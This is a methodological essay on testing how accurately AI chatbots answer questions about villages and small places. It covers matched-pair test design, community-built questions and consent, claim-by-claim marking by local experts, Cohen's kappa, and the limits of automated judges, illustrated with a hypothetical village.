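Questions should be worded as a resident would plausibly type them, with the county and state added where the place name is ambiguous. They should also allow "I don't know" as an answer. A tight limit on the length of replies may cut off warnings that an answer is uncertain. LocalBench's limit was 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. It also helps to ask some questions in a second wording, since a gap that appears with only one wording may have little to do with the places.

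Answers also vary between runs. If a model answers a question correctly six times in ten, three runs will be all right or all wrong only 28% of the time ($0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28$), so a single run is a poor guide to what the next user will see. Gao and colleagues ran LocalBench three times but set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. This makes answers more repeatable but hides some of the variation users see. De la Fuente and colleagues left the temperature at each company's default but asked each question only once. A local test should use the default temperature and ask each question several times. Extra runs don't add places, though, so they do little to reduce the uncertainty about villages in general.

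Finally, the evaluator needs to record what was tested and when. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after The Washington Post contacted them, and Amazon said it had paused Alexa's guides. Anyone who repeated the test after that would have been testing different products. It is therefore best to finish collecting answers before contacting a company. The record for each answer should include the product, the model version if the product shows it, the type of account, the date and time, the location setting, whether the model searched, the exact question and the full reply.

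### An example with 40 places

Suppose an evaluator runs a test in one large US state. The evaluator uses the official lists to draw 20 small places at random, each with fewer than 2,500 people and in a nonmetropolitan county, and 20 large places, each with at least 50,000 people. The evaluator pairs each small place with a large one that has the same form of local government and, where possible, is in the same part of the state. Using one state keeps state law the same for every place, but the result won't necessarily apply elsewhere.

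One pair consists of Orrin Falls, a village of 640 people, and Haldane, a city of 82,000. Every place gets ten questions: two about services, one about an officeholder, two about boundaries and jurisdiction, two about local history, one that invites confusion with a namesake or neighbour, one about a recent change, and one about something that doesn't exist. Three of the questions for Orrin Falls are as follows, with the county and state left out here:

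1. Who is the municipal clerk of Orrin Falls?
2. Which fire department answers emergency calls in Orrin Falls?
3. In what year did the Orrin Falls Railway Museum close?

The questions for Haldane are the same apart from the name. Neither place has ever had a railway museum, so a good answer to the third question is that there is no record of one. The second question shows why the evaluator needs to check how well a model could score by guessing. A model that always answered with a fire department named after the place might be right for 19 of the 20 cities but only 8 of the 20 villages, because many villages rely on a neighbouring town or a rural fire district. The evaluator keeps the question because the answer matters to residents, and reports these guessing scores beside the models' scores.

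The test has 400 questions, 200 for each group. With search off and on, and three runs of each, it produces 2,400 replies per product. The gap in accuracy is the average difference within pairs:

$$G = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}(L_i - S_i)$$

Here $L_i$ is the share of questions about the large place in pair $i$ that the model answers correctly, averaged over the three runs, and $S_i$ is the same share for the small place. The evaluator calculates $G$ separately for search off and search on. If a model averages eight right answers out of ten for Haldane and five for Orrin Falls, that pair contributes a difference of 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

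## Building a test with a community

An outsider could write all ten questions about Orrin Falls from a template without visiting. Residents can tell the evaluator what the template misses: what people in the village need to ask, which facts nobody has published, and which wrong answers someone might act on.

### What residents add

The same subject can call for different questions in different places. *Samiksha*, a large test of AI models in Indian languages by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, gives the example of safe drinking water. In one community, people who ask about it want to know about the testing of a particular well, while in another they want to know whether they can afford a connection to the municipal supply. If an evaluator asks about well testing in both places, the answer for the second community will be of no use to the people there.

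Residents also know things that have never been online. *Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) includes an example from a workshop in Atlanta, where a participant described walking home from a festival in the rain for almost an hour, in muddy boots and without proper sidewalks. An evaluator can walk the route to check the claim about sidewalks, and a visitor might well ask an assistant whether the route is walkable.

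An outsider can easily miss an error if the answer would be right somewhere else. When Bhat and colleagues asked models in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, one answer referred to bKash, Nagad and Rocket, which are payment services in Bangladesh. The question came from India but didn't name a country, so the model's guess was understandable. The answer was useless in Kolkata, as a Bengali speaker there would have seen at once, but one in Dhaka would have seen nothing wrong with it. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding that annotators from outside a region were more likely than local ones to accept stereotyped AI-generated images of it as representative.

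Residents are a good source of questions, but their answers need checking like anyone else's. They can misremember a date or disagree about who ran the school.

### Health questions from India

Hamna and colleagues describe the pilot for Samiksha, which three organisations ran between June and August 2025: Karya, which pays people in India for data work; the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI; and Microsoft Research India. The team began by interviewing five civil-society organisations that work in health. It had hoped to collect sample questions and ideal answers, but the organisations had little time, so it settled for a few hour-long conversations with each. From these it derived eight themes, such as maternal health and senior care, and a category for everything else.

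Fifteen paid data workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, wrote 810 questions that they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Many describe a dilemma that a medical exam would leave out. For example, one worker asked what to do when older women at home say that a mother should breastfeed immediately after birth but doctors at the hospital prevent it.

The coordinators' examples influenced what the writers wrote. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. This could be a serious problem in a village test with only three or four writers, because one example about the clinic might lead all of them to write about the clinic. It is safer to ask residents for their own questions before showing them any examples.

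Next, 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated answers from the models Sarvam-M, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They judged whether each answer was clear, helpful, complete and accurate by choosing "yes", "somewhat" or "no". Qwen3 had the highest average rating and Llama the lowest.

The raters had no reference answers. Hamna and colleagues explain that good medical reference answers take experts a lot of time to write and that lay workers can't write them reliably. They also argue that the questions were open-ended and depended on people's circumstances, so a single official answer would have brought back the institutional bias the project wanted to avoid. This is a good argument for a question about a father who won't stop eating salty snacks, but a weaker one for whether a woman can get pregnant during her period, which has a medical answer.

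The pilot's "accuracy" score records whether an answer seems right to a lay reader. The rating form asked whether the information seemed trustworthy and correct "based on general knowledge". A confident error about a village could score very well, because the rater has nothing to compare it with. The raters said accuracy was hard to judge, and the team concluded that experts should assess it separately. Automated judges don't solve the problem, since their scores agreed only weakly with the raters'.

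The pilot also collected 260 questions that came closer to testing local facts, which the workers translated and adapted from chatbot logs. One asked on which days pregnant and breastfeeding mothers have their check-ups under a particular government scheme. A local health worker could probably answer that in a few seconds. The team never tested the models on these questions, partly because references to schemes and medicines don't carry over well between languages and regions. For a local test, that is a reason to include such questions, because an answer that holds in only one region can show whether a model answers accurately about that region.

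### The larger Samiksha study

The full version of Samiksha has 23,785 questions about health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. Bhat and colleagues say they interviewed 14 civil-society organisations, though their breakdown by field adds up to 13. They tested 17 models and had people rate 14 of them. An earlier account, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, gives more than 25,000 questions and six fields, so the two sets of totals aren't interchangeable.

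Raters in the pilot had struggled to judge accuracy, so the team replaced accuracy ratings with trust ratings. Raters now said whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it only after checking, or want an expert to look at it. This is a more honest description of what a lay reader can report, but it doesn't show which answers are false. Trust ratings would be more useful alongside an answer key. If the key shows that a claim is false and most residents say they would trust it completely, the evaluator has found an answer that is likely to mislead people.

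Rankings also depended on how the team asked for ratings. When raters scored answers one at a time, GPT-5 came last of the 14 models, 0.25 points behind the best on a scale from 1 to 3. When they chose the better of two answers, it came second. This may be because the form for single answers asked raters to tick faults such as excessive length and poor word choice, and Bhat and colleagues found GPT-5's answers wordy and full of jargon. Neither ranking can show which models were factually accurate.

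In the study, one user wrote in Kannada that there was a primary health centre "in our village" and asked what facilities it had and whether it performed surgery. The model listed what such centres generally offer, as though describing that particular centre. It couldn't have known which village the user meant, and Bhat and colleagues say that it should have asked. A local test can include a few questions like this, without a place name, to see whether an assistant asks where the user is.

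### Workshops in Atlanta

*Collective Narrative Grounding* reports on three workshops with 24 Atlanta residents aged 18 to 55, held at a university. Participants marked places that mattered to them on a satellite map projected onto a table. Facilitators then asked for stories instead of opinions, for example about the last time someone had visited an area.

The researchers designed a record that gives each story's time and place, its factual claims, and whether the community has verified, disputed or retracted it. An evaluator can use the same format to separate the claim that a street has no sidewalk from the story of walking home along it, and to preserve disagreements that a single reference answer would hide.

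The team also examined 1,000 wrong answers that models had given on LocalBench. Two trained judges assigned each answer to one of eight categories and agreed on 87% of them before discussing the rest. The four largest categories were as follows:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Factual gap | 31.8% |
| Cultural misunderstanding | 23.4% |
| Geographic confusion | 12.4% |
| Wrong or outdated time | 9.1% |

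Together they account for 76.7% of the errors, and Gao and colleagues argue that stories from residents could address most of these. That seems too optimistic for LocalBench, because more than 6,000 of its questions concern official statistics, and few people at a workshop would know, for example, what share of their county's cropland was fertilised. Another table in the paper lists knowledge gaps at 67.3% and outdated information at 15.8%, but its four shares add up to more than 100%, so the categories must overlap. The audit is more useful as a checklist of errors to look for than as an estimate of how common each one is.

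The team tested GPT-5 on 20 questions based on the workshops to check whether the workshop stories contain facts that models lack. A resident and a researcher marked the answers and judged 4 fully correct, 12 partly correct or vague, and 3 wrong. These add up to only 19, and the markers' reported agreement of 84.2% matches 16 out of 19, so one answer was probably dropped before marking. Twenty questions are too few for a precise error rate. The wrong answers typically named the wrong local official, confused nearby places or gave outdated details of an event.

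Gao and colleagues propose letting models consult the residents' stories. They report that the stories contained the missing facts in most cases where GPT-5 fell short, which is unsurprising because the questions came from the same workshops. They didn't give GPT-5 the stories and ask again, so the study doesn't show how much the stories would help or whether the model would repeat a disputed story as fact. The results from Atlanta, a large city, also may not apply to a village, where it would be much harder to find 24 participants and keep them anonymous.

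### Tools for writing and collecting questions

Weval is a free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project on which anyone can write a test and run it on many models. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the invented example of a teacher in rural Montana whose AI assistant plans trips to museums and zoos that are hours away. According to Weval's documentation, the author of a test lists the questions and what a good answer should contain, and can add a source and an ideal answer. By default, two language models judge the replies.

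For local facts, the author has to put the fact itself in the marking criteria. A criterion such as "States that the school closed in 1974" lets the judge compare the reply with the date. If the criterion is only "Gives the correct closing date of the school", the judge probably has no correct date to check against. Ideal answers are optional, so a test can produce a precise-looking score even if it contains no verified facts.

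Another approach is to collect questions that people have already asked. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that lets users share a ChatGPT conversation with a note on what they wanted and whether they got it. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but students did not get what they wanted in 23.1% of the conversations, so satisfaction ratings alone would have hidden many failures.

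The researchers counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one. This method can't find errors that the user didn't notice, such as a plausible but wrong date for a village event. With the users' permission, a town clerk or librarian could read the same conversations and find some of those errors. The conversations would also show how people word their questions, which is hard for outsiders to guess.

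### Questions that only seem local

A question can name a local place or breed without requiring local knowledge. Someone with veterinary training wrote 420 open-ended questions about livestock in Nigeria and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which got 43% fully right. The author said that general veterinary knowledge wasn't enough to answer the questions, and a reader asked how such a small and dated model had done so well.

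The author replied with scores for six categories. The model scored 60% on tropical diseases, 42.9% on breeds and 35.7% on traditional animal medicine. The author took this decline as evidence that the model had learned what was in published sources but not what herders pass on by word of mouth. That may be right, but 35.7% is high for knowledge supposedly missing from the training text. The author drew the questions partly from published research and the Nigerian veterinary curriculum, so the training text may have included some of the material. Sensible general answers may also have earned full marks. The six category scores average 47%, so either the categories differ in size or the overall figure of 43% uses a different measure.

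Before running a test, an evaluator can check whether its questions require local knowledge by giving them to a well-informed outsider, such as a vet from another country or a clerk from another state, to answer without looking anything up. If the outsider gets a question right, general knowledge may be enough to answer it. The evaluator can also replace the village's name with another village's and ask the model again. If the answer stays the same and would still count as correct for the original village, the question probably doesn't test knowledge of that village.

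Some general questions are worth keeping. What to do when a power line falls is much the same in Orrin Falls as anywhere else, but a wrong answer could kill someone. The evaluator should score such questions separately, because correct answers to them may hide a model's lack of local knowledge.

### Finding people, and paying them

The best people to approach first are those who already answer residents' questions, such as the clerk, the librarian or the clinic nurse. They know what people ask, and often where the records are. Two of the organisations in the Samiksha pilot shared real questions from their chatbots, with the users' consent. The evaluator should then talk to farmers, elders and recent arrivals. Newcomers are especially useful because they still need to ask about things that longtime residents already know.

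A go-between whom people trust can help. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) describes a project that gathered information about dishes from around the world and relied on "community ambassadors" to link contributors with the researchers. It also cites earlier research showing that rural projects need extra support to make taking part easier. In a village, that could mean meeting at the library on a weekday evening, paying for childcare, or interviewing people by telephone.

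The Collective Intelligence Project found that terms such as "evals" and "judges" put its partners off, and concrete examples worked much better. An evaluator could show residents a printed chatbot answer about their village and ask what is wrong with it. In Atlanta, some participants were reluctant to tell stories. The facilitators treated them as the experts on their neighbourhood and began with their favourite places instead of local problems.

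Organizers should agree on a short time commitment with each person in advance. Most people can realistically give an hour to suggest questions and another to review the final wording. In Samiksha's later workshops with experts, Bhat and colleagues learned more from discussing a few questions in depth than from covering many. They recommend collecting numerical ratings separately and using meetings to discuss the reasons behind them.

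The pilot paid 10 rupees (about 12 US cents) for each question and 20 rupees for each rated answer. Each writer produced 54 new questions on average, earning about 540 rupees for them. The civil-society organisations received nothing, though the team plans to pay them as the project grows. The 26 students who tested MonitrLLM were entered in a raffle for six $50 gift cards. The prizes averaged less than $12 per student, and at least 20 students won nothing.

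For a local test, paying people by the hour is usually better than paying per question. Paying per question encourages easy questions, because someone gets the same amount for asking when the library opens as for spending an afternoon finding out when the school closed. The hourly rate should also cover travel and time spent checking records. Some public employees can't accept payment, so the evaluator could offer a donation to the library or historical society instead.

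These projects also leave out many of the people who know a small place best. None of the 15 question writers in the Samiksha pilot was over 36, all but one had at least an undergraduate education, and all used chatbots regularly. Nobody in the Atlanta workshops was over 55. A village test with the same age limits would exclude most people who remember the school before it closed. Seasonal workers, people who don't speak the main language and those who have quarrelled with the council are also easy to miss. Evaluators should record whom they invited as well as who came, because comparing the two shows which groups may be missing.

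### Consent, ownership and withdrawal

Contributors need to know which companies will receive the questions, what the evaluator will publish and how to withdraw. Removing names may not be enough to protect people. In a village of 640, a question about the fire at the bakery may identify a family. Gao and colleagues note that more specific stories are more useful but easier to trace to a person, and that people may regret sharing something once an AI system can retrieve it. The evaluator should therefore ask for consent at the meeting and again after the contributor has seen the final wording.

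Any promise about withdrawal has to fit how the evaluator publishes the test. In Atlanta, the residents who checked the stories could withdraw or redact material at any time, and the students using MonitrLLM could view and delete their own submissions. Any test contributed to Weval's public collection enters the public domain under a CC0 licence, so anyone may copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. If an evaluator plans to publish this way, contributors need to know the date after which they can no longer withdraw.

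Marking can also disclose unpublished facts. Asking a model when the chapel closed reveals only the question, but an automated judge must also be given the date. Weval reaches its default judges through OpenRouter, which passes requests to outside model providers. If residents want to keep a fact private, the evaluator can mark the answer by hand or use a judge model that runs on their own computer.

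Individual consent isn't enough when a community holds knowledge collectively. *IKTRACE* (2026) sets out the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 CARE principles for Indigenous data. The table shows one way to apply them to a local test.

| Principle | Possible requirement for a local test |
|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community receives the results in a form it can use, such as a list of errors to report |
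| Authority to control | The community's governing body decides what the evaluator may ask, store and publish |
| Responsibility | The evaluator explains how they use the material and reports back |
| Ethics | The community's view of harm decides what stays out, even if a question would be informative |

*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains that First Nations in Canada also use the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. For a test, possession means that the community can keep the answer key on its own computers and let the evaluator use it there. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, wrote its own licence for its language recordings and turned down companies that offered to buy them.

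These principles can conflict with the usual preference for open data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fully open collection can still violate a community's authority over its knowledge. An evaluator should therefore approach the tribal council, or its equivalent, before approaching individual elders. If the council refuses, the evaluator should report the refusal instead of quietly substituting another place, which would bias the sample.

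### How much control to share

Some researchers want communities to do much more than suggest questions. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review which found that most projects inform or consult people and few share control with them. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) recounts that critics call it "participation washing" when a project benefits its designers at the participants' expense. That criticism applies to local tests, since residents may spend several evenings finding errors that no company then corrects. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that governance frameworks rarely provide a way to tie community input to changes in a system. If residents control the test, they can at least publish the errors themselves and run it again.

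Deep participation is expensive, though. Paying two residents from each of the 20 small places in the example for four hours each, at $30 an hour, would cost $4,800 before travel and staff time. Including residents of the 20 large places would double that. Deep participation may also give the most influence to people with free time and strong opinions. Ojewale and colleagues warn that when contributing takes a lot of effort, the people who still take part tend to have particular motives, which biases the data.

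The benefit of building a test with a community is harder to estimate than the cost, because neither Samiksha nor the Atlanta study compared its questions with ones that outsiders had written about the same places. An evaluator could make this comparison cheaply in a few villages by having residents and outsiders write ten questions each, mixing the questions together, and asking other residents which ones they would need answered. If the two sets did equally well, a short consultation would be enough for choosing questions.

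Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to start small. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests having a language model draft the marking criteria, showing them to community members, and involving those members more deeply if the criteria differ a lot from their own understanding. For Orrin Falls, the evaluator could show the ten template questions to two or three residents and arrange a longer meeting if the residents find several irrelevant or misleading. This shortcut suits public facts, but it doesn't replace the community's authority over knowledge that it holds collectively.

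The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that communities should write their own tests and that a platform can then combine the results. Scores from different tests can't be compared the way scores from matched questions can, but this is the easiest objection to meet. The evaluator can keep the ten matched questions in every place, calculate the gap $G$ from those alone, and add five questions that the residents choose. The evaluator then reports the residents' questions separately for each village, along with who chose them and why.

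## Having local experts mark answers claim by claim

A short question can reveal only errors its writer thought to look for. The ten questions about Orrin Falls include one about the clerk and one about a railway museum, but none would show that a model puts the village on the wrong river or gives it an annual fair it never held. If the evaluator asks for a page about Orrin Falls, the answer can include claims the evaluator didn't think to ask about, and local experts can check every claim in it.

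In January 2024, testers asked GPT-4 how to register to vote in Nevada, and its answer added that anyone convicted of a felony would first need to have their civil rights restored. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) explain in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that Nevada restores voting rights automatically on release from prison. An answer key that covered only the steps for registering would have missed this error.

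Errors also become more common as an answer goes on. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found this in biographies written by three models. They suggest this happens because biographies open with the facts that training text repeats most, such as nationality, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A page about a village may well follow the same pattern, starting with its county and ending with the history of its chapel.

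A page written by the model can't replace the matched questions, though, because it can leave out facts the model would get wrong if asked. For example, a page that gave only the county and state of Orrin Falls would be useless even if both were correct.

### Splitting a page into claims

Min and colleagues broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and calculated the share that English Wikipedia supported. They did this because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. "The Orrin Falls school, built in 1911, closed in 1974 and now houses the library" makes at least three claims, and a single mark for the sentence wouldn't show which one was wrong. The scores, now out of date, were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80%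 for the people its training text mentioned most to 16% for those it mentioned least.

Later tools automate more of the work. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), SAFE searches the web for evidence on each claim, VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, and FaStFact reads longer passages from the pages it finds. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore.

These tools all need published evidence, so they are poorly suited to checking answers about villages. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried several of them on claims from AI-written research reports. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims, and checkers of its type often labelled a claim "unsupported" when a search failed. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) checked biographies against Wikipedia articles in several languages and found that the scores were less accurate when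 the articles were shorter. They note that many local politicians have no English article.

FActScore's labels cause a related problem, because "not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. For example, the label was used for a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, which his page didn't mention. A claim's absence from a long article on an actor is some evidence against it, but its absence from a two-sentence article on a village is almost none. A local test therefore needs separate marks for false and uncheckable claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates them by labelling claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. For places, it also helps to separate outdated claims from those that were never true.

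The procedure for a village is as follows:

1. Ask the model for a page of about 400 words on the village, giving the county and state, and save the full reply.
2. Split the page into single claims. A language model can draft the list, but a person should correct it. Set aside claims that aren't about the village.
3. Give the list to two local experts without naming the model. Working separately, they mark each claim true, false, outdated or uncheckable, and note how they know.
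4. Record whether the page stated each claim flatly, hedged it or told the reader to check it.
5. Look for evidence on every claim that the experts marked differently. If none turns up within an agreed time, mark the claim uncheckable.

Setting aside general claims stops a model from raising its score by padding the page with safe facts about the state. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore give credit for supported claims even when those claims are irrelevant to the request. Removing irrelevant claims lowered scores by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that wrote long answers.

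### A worked example with 30 claims

Suppose a model's page on Orrin Falls contains 35 claims, five of them about the county or state. The village clerk and a retired librarian mark the other 30 as follows.

| Clerk's mark | Librarian: true | Librarian: false | Librarian: outdated | Librarian: uncheckable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| False | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
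| Outdated | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncheckable | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 30 |

The librarian and the clerk agree on 23 claims and differ on seven. School board minutes show that the librarian was right to mark the school's closing date false, and a notice on the clinic's door shows that the opening hours in the answer are outdated. An old newspaper confirms the date of a mill fire, which the clerk had marked false. On the last four claims, one expert had chosen "true" and the other "uncheckable". A deed confirms one of these claims, and the other three remain uncheckable.

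The final count is 16 true, 5 false, 3 outdated and 6 uncheckable claims. The false and outdated claims make eight errors, but the error rate depends on how the evaluator counts the uncheckable ones. The table also shows the result for Haldane, assuming that 5 of its 30 claims are wrong and 1 is uncheckable.

| Treatment of uncheckable claims | Orrin Falls | Haldane | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 8/30 = 27% | 5/30 = 17% | 10 points |
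| Leave them out | 8/24 = 33% | 5/29 = 17% | 16 points |
| Count them as errors | 14/30 = 47% | 6/30 = 20% | 27 points |

The same marks produce an accuracy gap between village and city of anywhere from 10 to 27 points, depending on how the evaluator counts the claims that experts couldn't check. Leaving those claims out assumes that they are wrong as often as the others, but they are probably wrong more often, because an invented event leaves no record. The evaluator should publish the gap all three ways, with uncheckable claims left out, counted as right, and counted as wrong.

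A similar choice affected FActScore's own results. The human annotators labelled some claims irrelevant, and the published scores count these as failures. Perplexity made many irrelevant claims because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about. Excluding those claims would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

If one of the page's eight wrong claims about Orrin Falls includes the hedge "reportedly" and the other seven have no hedge, those seven are confident errors.

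### Measuring agreement between experts

The clerk and the librarian agreed on 77% of the claims, but they would have agreed on some by chance, since both marked most claims true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each expert had kept their own totals for the four marks but assigned the marks to claims at random. In the example,

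$$p_e = \frac{18\times17 + 5\times5 + 2\times3 + 5\times5}{30^2} \approx 0.402, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.767-0.402}{1-0.402} \approx 0.61$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With only 30 claims the estimate is rough, and these marks are consistent with values from about 0.36 to 0.86. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and can handle three or more experts, which is one reason *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it.

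Raw agreement can be badly misleading when most claims are true. If two experts each marked 27 claims true and 3 false, but chose different false ones, they would agree on 80% of the claims without agreeing on any error. Kappa would be about −0.11. It makes sense to publish the full table of marks alongside kappa so that readers can see where the experts differed.

Low agreement between experts sometimes means that a claim was vague. For example, a school may have "closed" when the last class left or when the district sold the building. Low agreement can also mean that the community disagrees. The mill owner's family may say that the mill closed because of a strike, while the workers' families say that the owner had already planned to move. A vote between two experts won't resolve this, so the evaluator should record both accounts and report whether the model presented one as settled fact.

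The choice of experts also matters, even when they agree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared an automated judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so they weren't rating at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's did. Narayanan couldn't identify the cause, partly because the panels had followed different procedures. A panel of council officials and a panel of farmers might likewise each be consistent and still give a model different scores, so anyone publishing a local test should state who marked the answers.

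### The AI Democracy Projects test of 2024

Local officials helped mark AI models' answers in an early test, run in January 2024 by the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Angwin and colleagues describe how more than 40 election officials, AI researchers, journalists and other experts rated 130 answers from GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral to 26 questions that voters might ask. Many questions concerned places the experts knew, such as where to vote in a particular zip code.

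Teams of two to six people read the answers on a shared screen and looked up claims they doubted. Each member then voted on whether the answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. A majority of the team voted "inaccurate" for 51% of the answers, and at least one member did for 63%. GPT-4 did best. Majorities judged 19% of its answers inaccurate, compared with more than 60% for each of Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

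These percentages describe whole answers, so they don't measure how many claims were wrong. If every claim had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the rest, an answer with 14 claims would have a 51% chance of containing at least one error ($1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$). The true share of wrong claims could have been 5% or much higher. Answers with more claims also have more chances to include an error, which may partly explain why inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

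The voting had weaknesses too. The organisers had wanted secret votes, but members voted aloud or by show of hands, so some may have followed a confident colleague. Members could also see which model had written each answer. The organisers didn't assign people to teams at random, and the teams mostly marked different questions, which makes it hard to tell a strict team from a difficult set of questions. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the test used developer interfaces rather than its consumer chatbot. All five models are long out of date, so the test is now more useful as a lesson in method than as evidence about AI.

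### How experts go wrong

Experts can be wrong even in their own fields. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports on subjects they had published on, and hid claims already known to be true or false in the reports. The specialists reported high confidence but correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims. About four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected all of them would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted many of the errors.

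Over three more rounds, the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. When a specialist had been right and the AI was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer about five times in six, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. Claims about a village are usually simpler than claims about research, so a clerk working alone may well do better than the specialists' 60.8%. The evaluator can still easily copy the check by adding four or five claims with known answers, some of them false, to the experts' list and leaving them out of the model's score.

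Local experts can misremember when something happened because people often tie a date to a personal event. A parent may recall that the school closed the year their youngest child left, when it closed two years later. Asking experts how they know each answer helps show which answers rest on memory alone.

Local experts may be partisan when they mark claims about recent disputes. A councillor who campaigned for a new sewer may mark a fair account of its cost as false. The AI Democracy Projects invited officials from both main parties, and a village test can pair people from opposite sides of a local dispute.

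One-sided history is harder to catch, because both experts may have learned the same version. If the village's anniversary book describes its founders as settling empty land, two of their descendants may both mark that claim true, and this will count as agreement in the kappa score. The evaluator should therefore look for evidence on a random sample of the claims the experts agreed on, and consult someone outside the families who wrote the history, such as a tribal historian.

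People are also easily drawn into judging claims outside their own field. For example, a clerk who knows every permit may guess at the bus timetable. On one AI Democracy Projects team, only the election officials voted, apparently because the other members felt they didn't know the subject well enough. A local test should make it easy to abstain by including a "don't know" option, separate from "uncheckable", which means the expert looked for evidence and found none.

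### Whether an automated judge can replace the expert

Two findings about automated judges seem to conflict. For LocalBench, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini mark answers as correct or incorrect, and it matched human annotators in 96% of 200 cases. In the Samiksha pilot, Hamna and colleagues found that scores from two automated judges correlated only weakly with those of human raters, at about 0.13. The use of different measures doesn't explain the contrast, because 96% agreement would correspond to a correlation of about 0.92 if the LocalBench judge and the annotators each accepted about 40% of the answers.

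The main difference is the judges' task. LocalBench's judge received the reference answer and any supporting evidence, so it only had to check whether the answer matched the reference. Neither it nor the annotators needed to know anything about the county. Samiksha had no reference answers, so its judges and raters each had to form their own opinion of an open-ended health answer. Its automated judges also gave nearly every answer close to the top score, which left little variation to compare with the raters' scores.

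The results are therefore compatible, and neither measures whether a judge knows local facts. LocalBench's 96% would be just as high if some of its reference answers were false, because the judge and the annotators marked against the same answers. Samiksha's 0.13 doesn't show that the judges were wrong about the facts, since the raters also had trouble judging accuracy.

Other studies support this explanation. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the same five judges with the same three people on different tasks. On questions about culture, the judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other, but on two subjective scales the figures were only 58% and 66%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two raters who had the official answers to legal questions reached a kappa of 0.88 without needing specialist legal training. Comparing a reply with the right answer takes much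 less expertise than deciding what the right answer is.

Automated judges still make mistakes when they have an answer key. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, but nearly all the disagreements were answers that people accepted and it rejected. Its marks would have given an error rate of about 38%, compared with 28% from the human marks. If answers about villages tend to be vaguer, a local test using such a judge could show a rural gap caused partly by strict marking.

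A model acting as judge may also disregard the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 models to mark against them. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on one set of science questions, often because it rejected replies that matched the new reference. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Most models probably learned too little about Orrin Falls to contradict the key, so the risk is greatest when the key corrects an error that many web pages repeat, as it might for a congressional district.

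A second automated judge isn't a good check on the first. Samiksha's two judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, much higher than either had with people. It is better to have two people and the judge mark the same 100 or so replies against the key, and compare the judge's agreement with each person to the two people's agreement with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this comparison. On one measure, the judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the human marks, while kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

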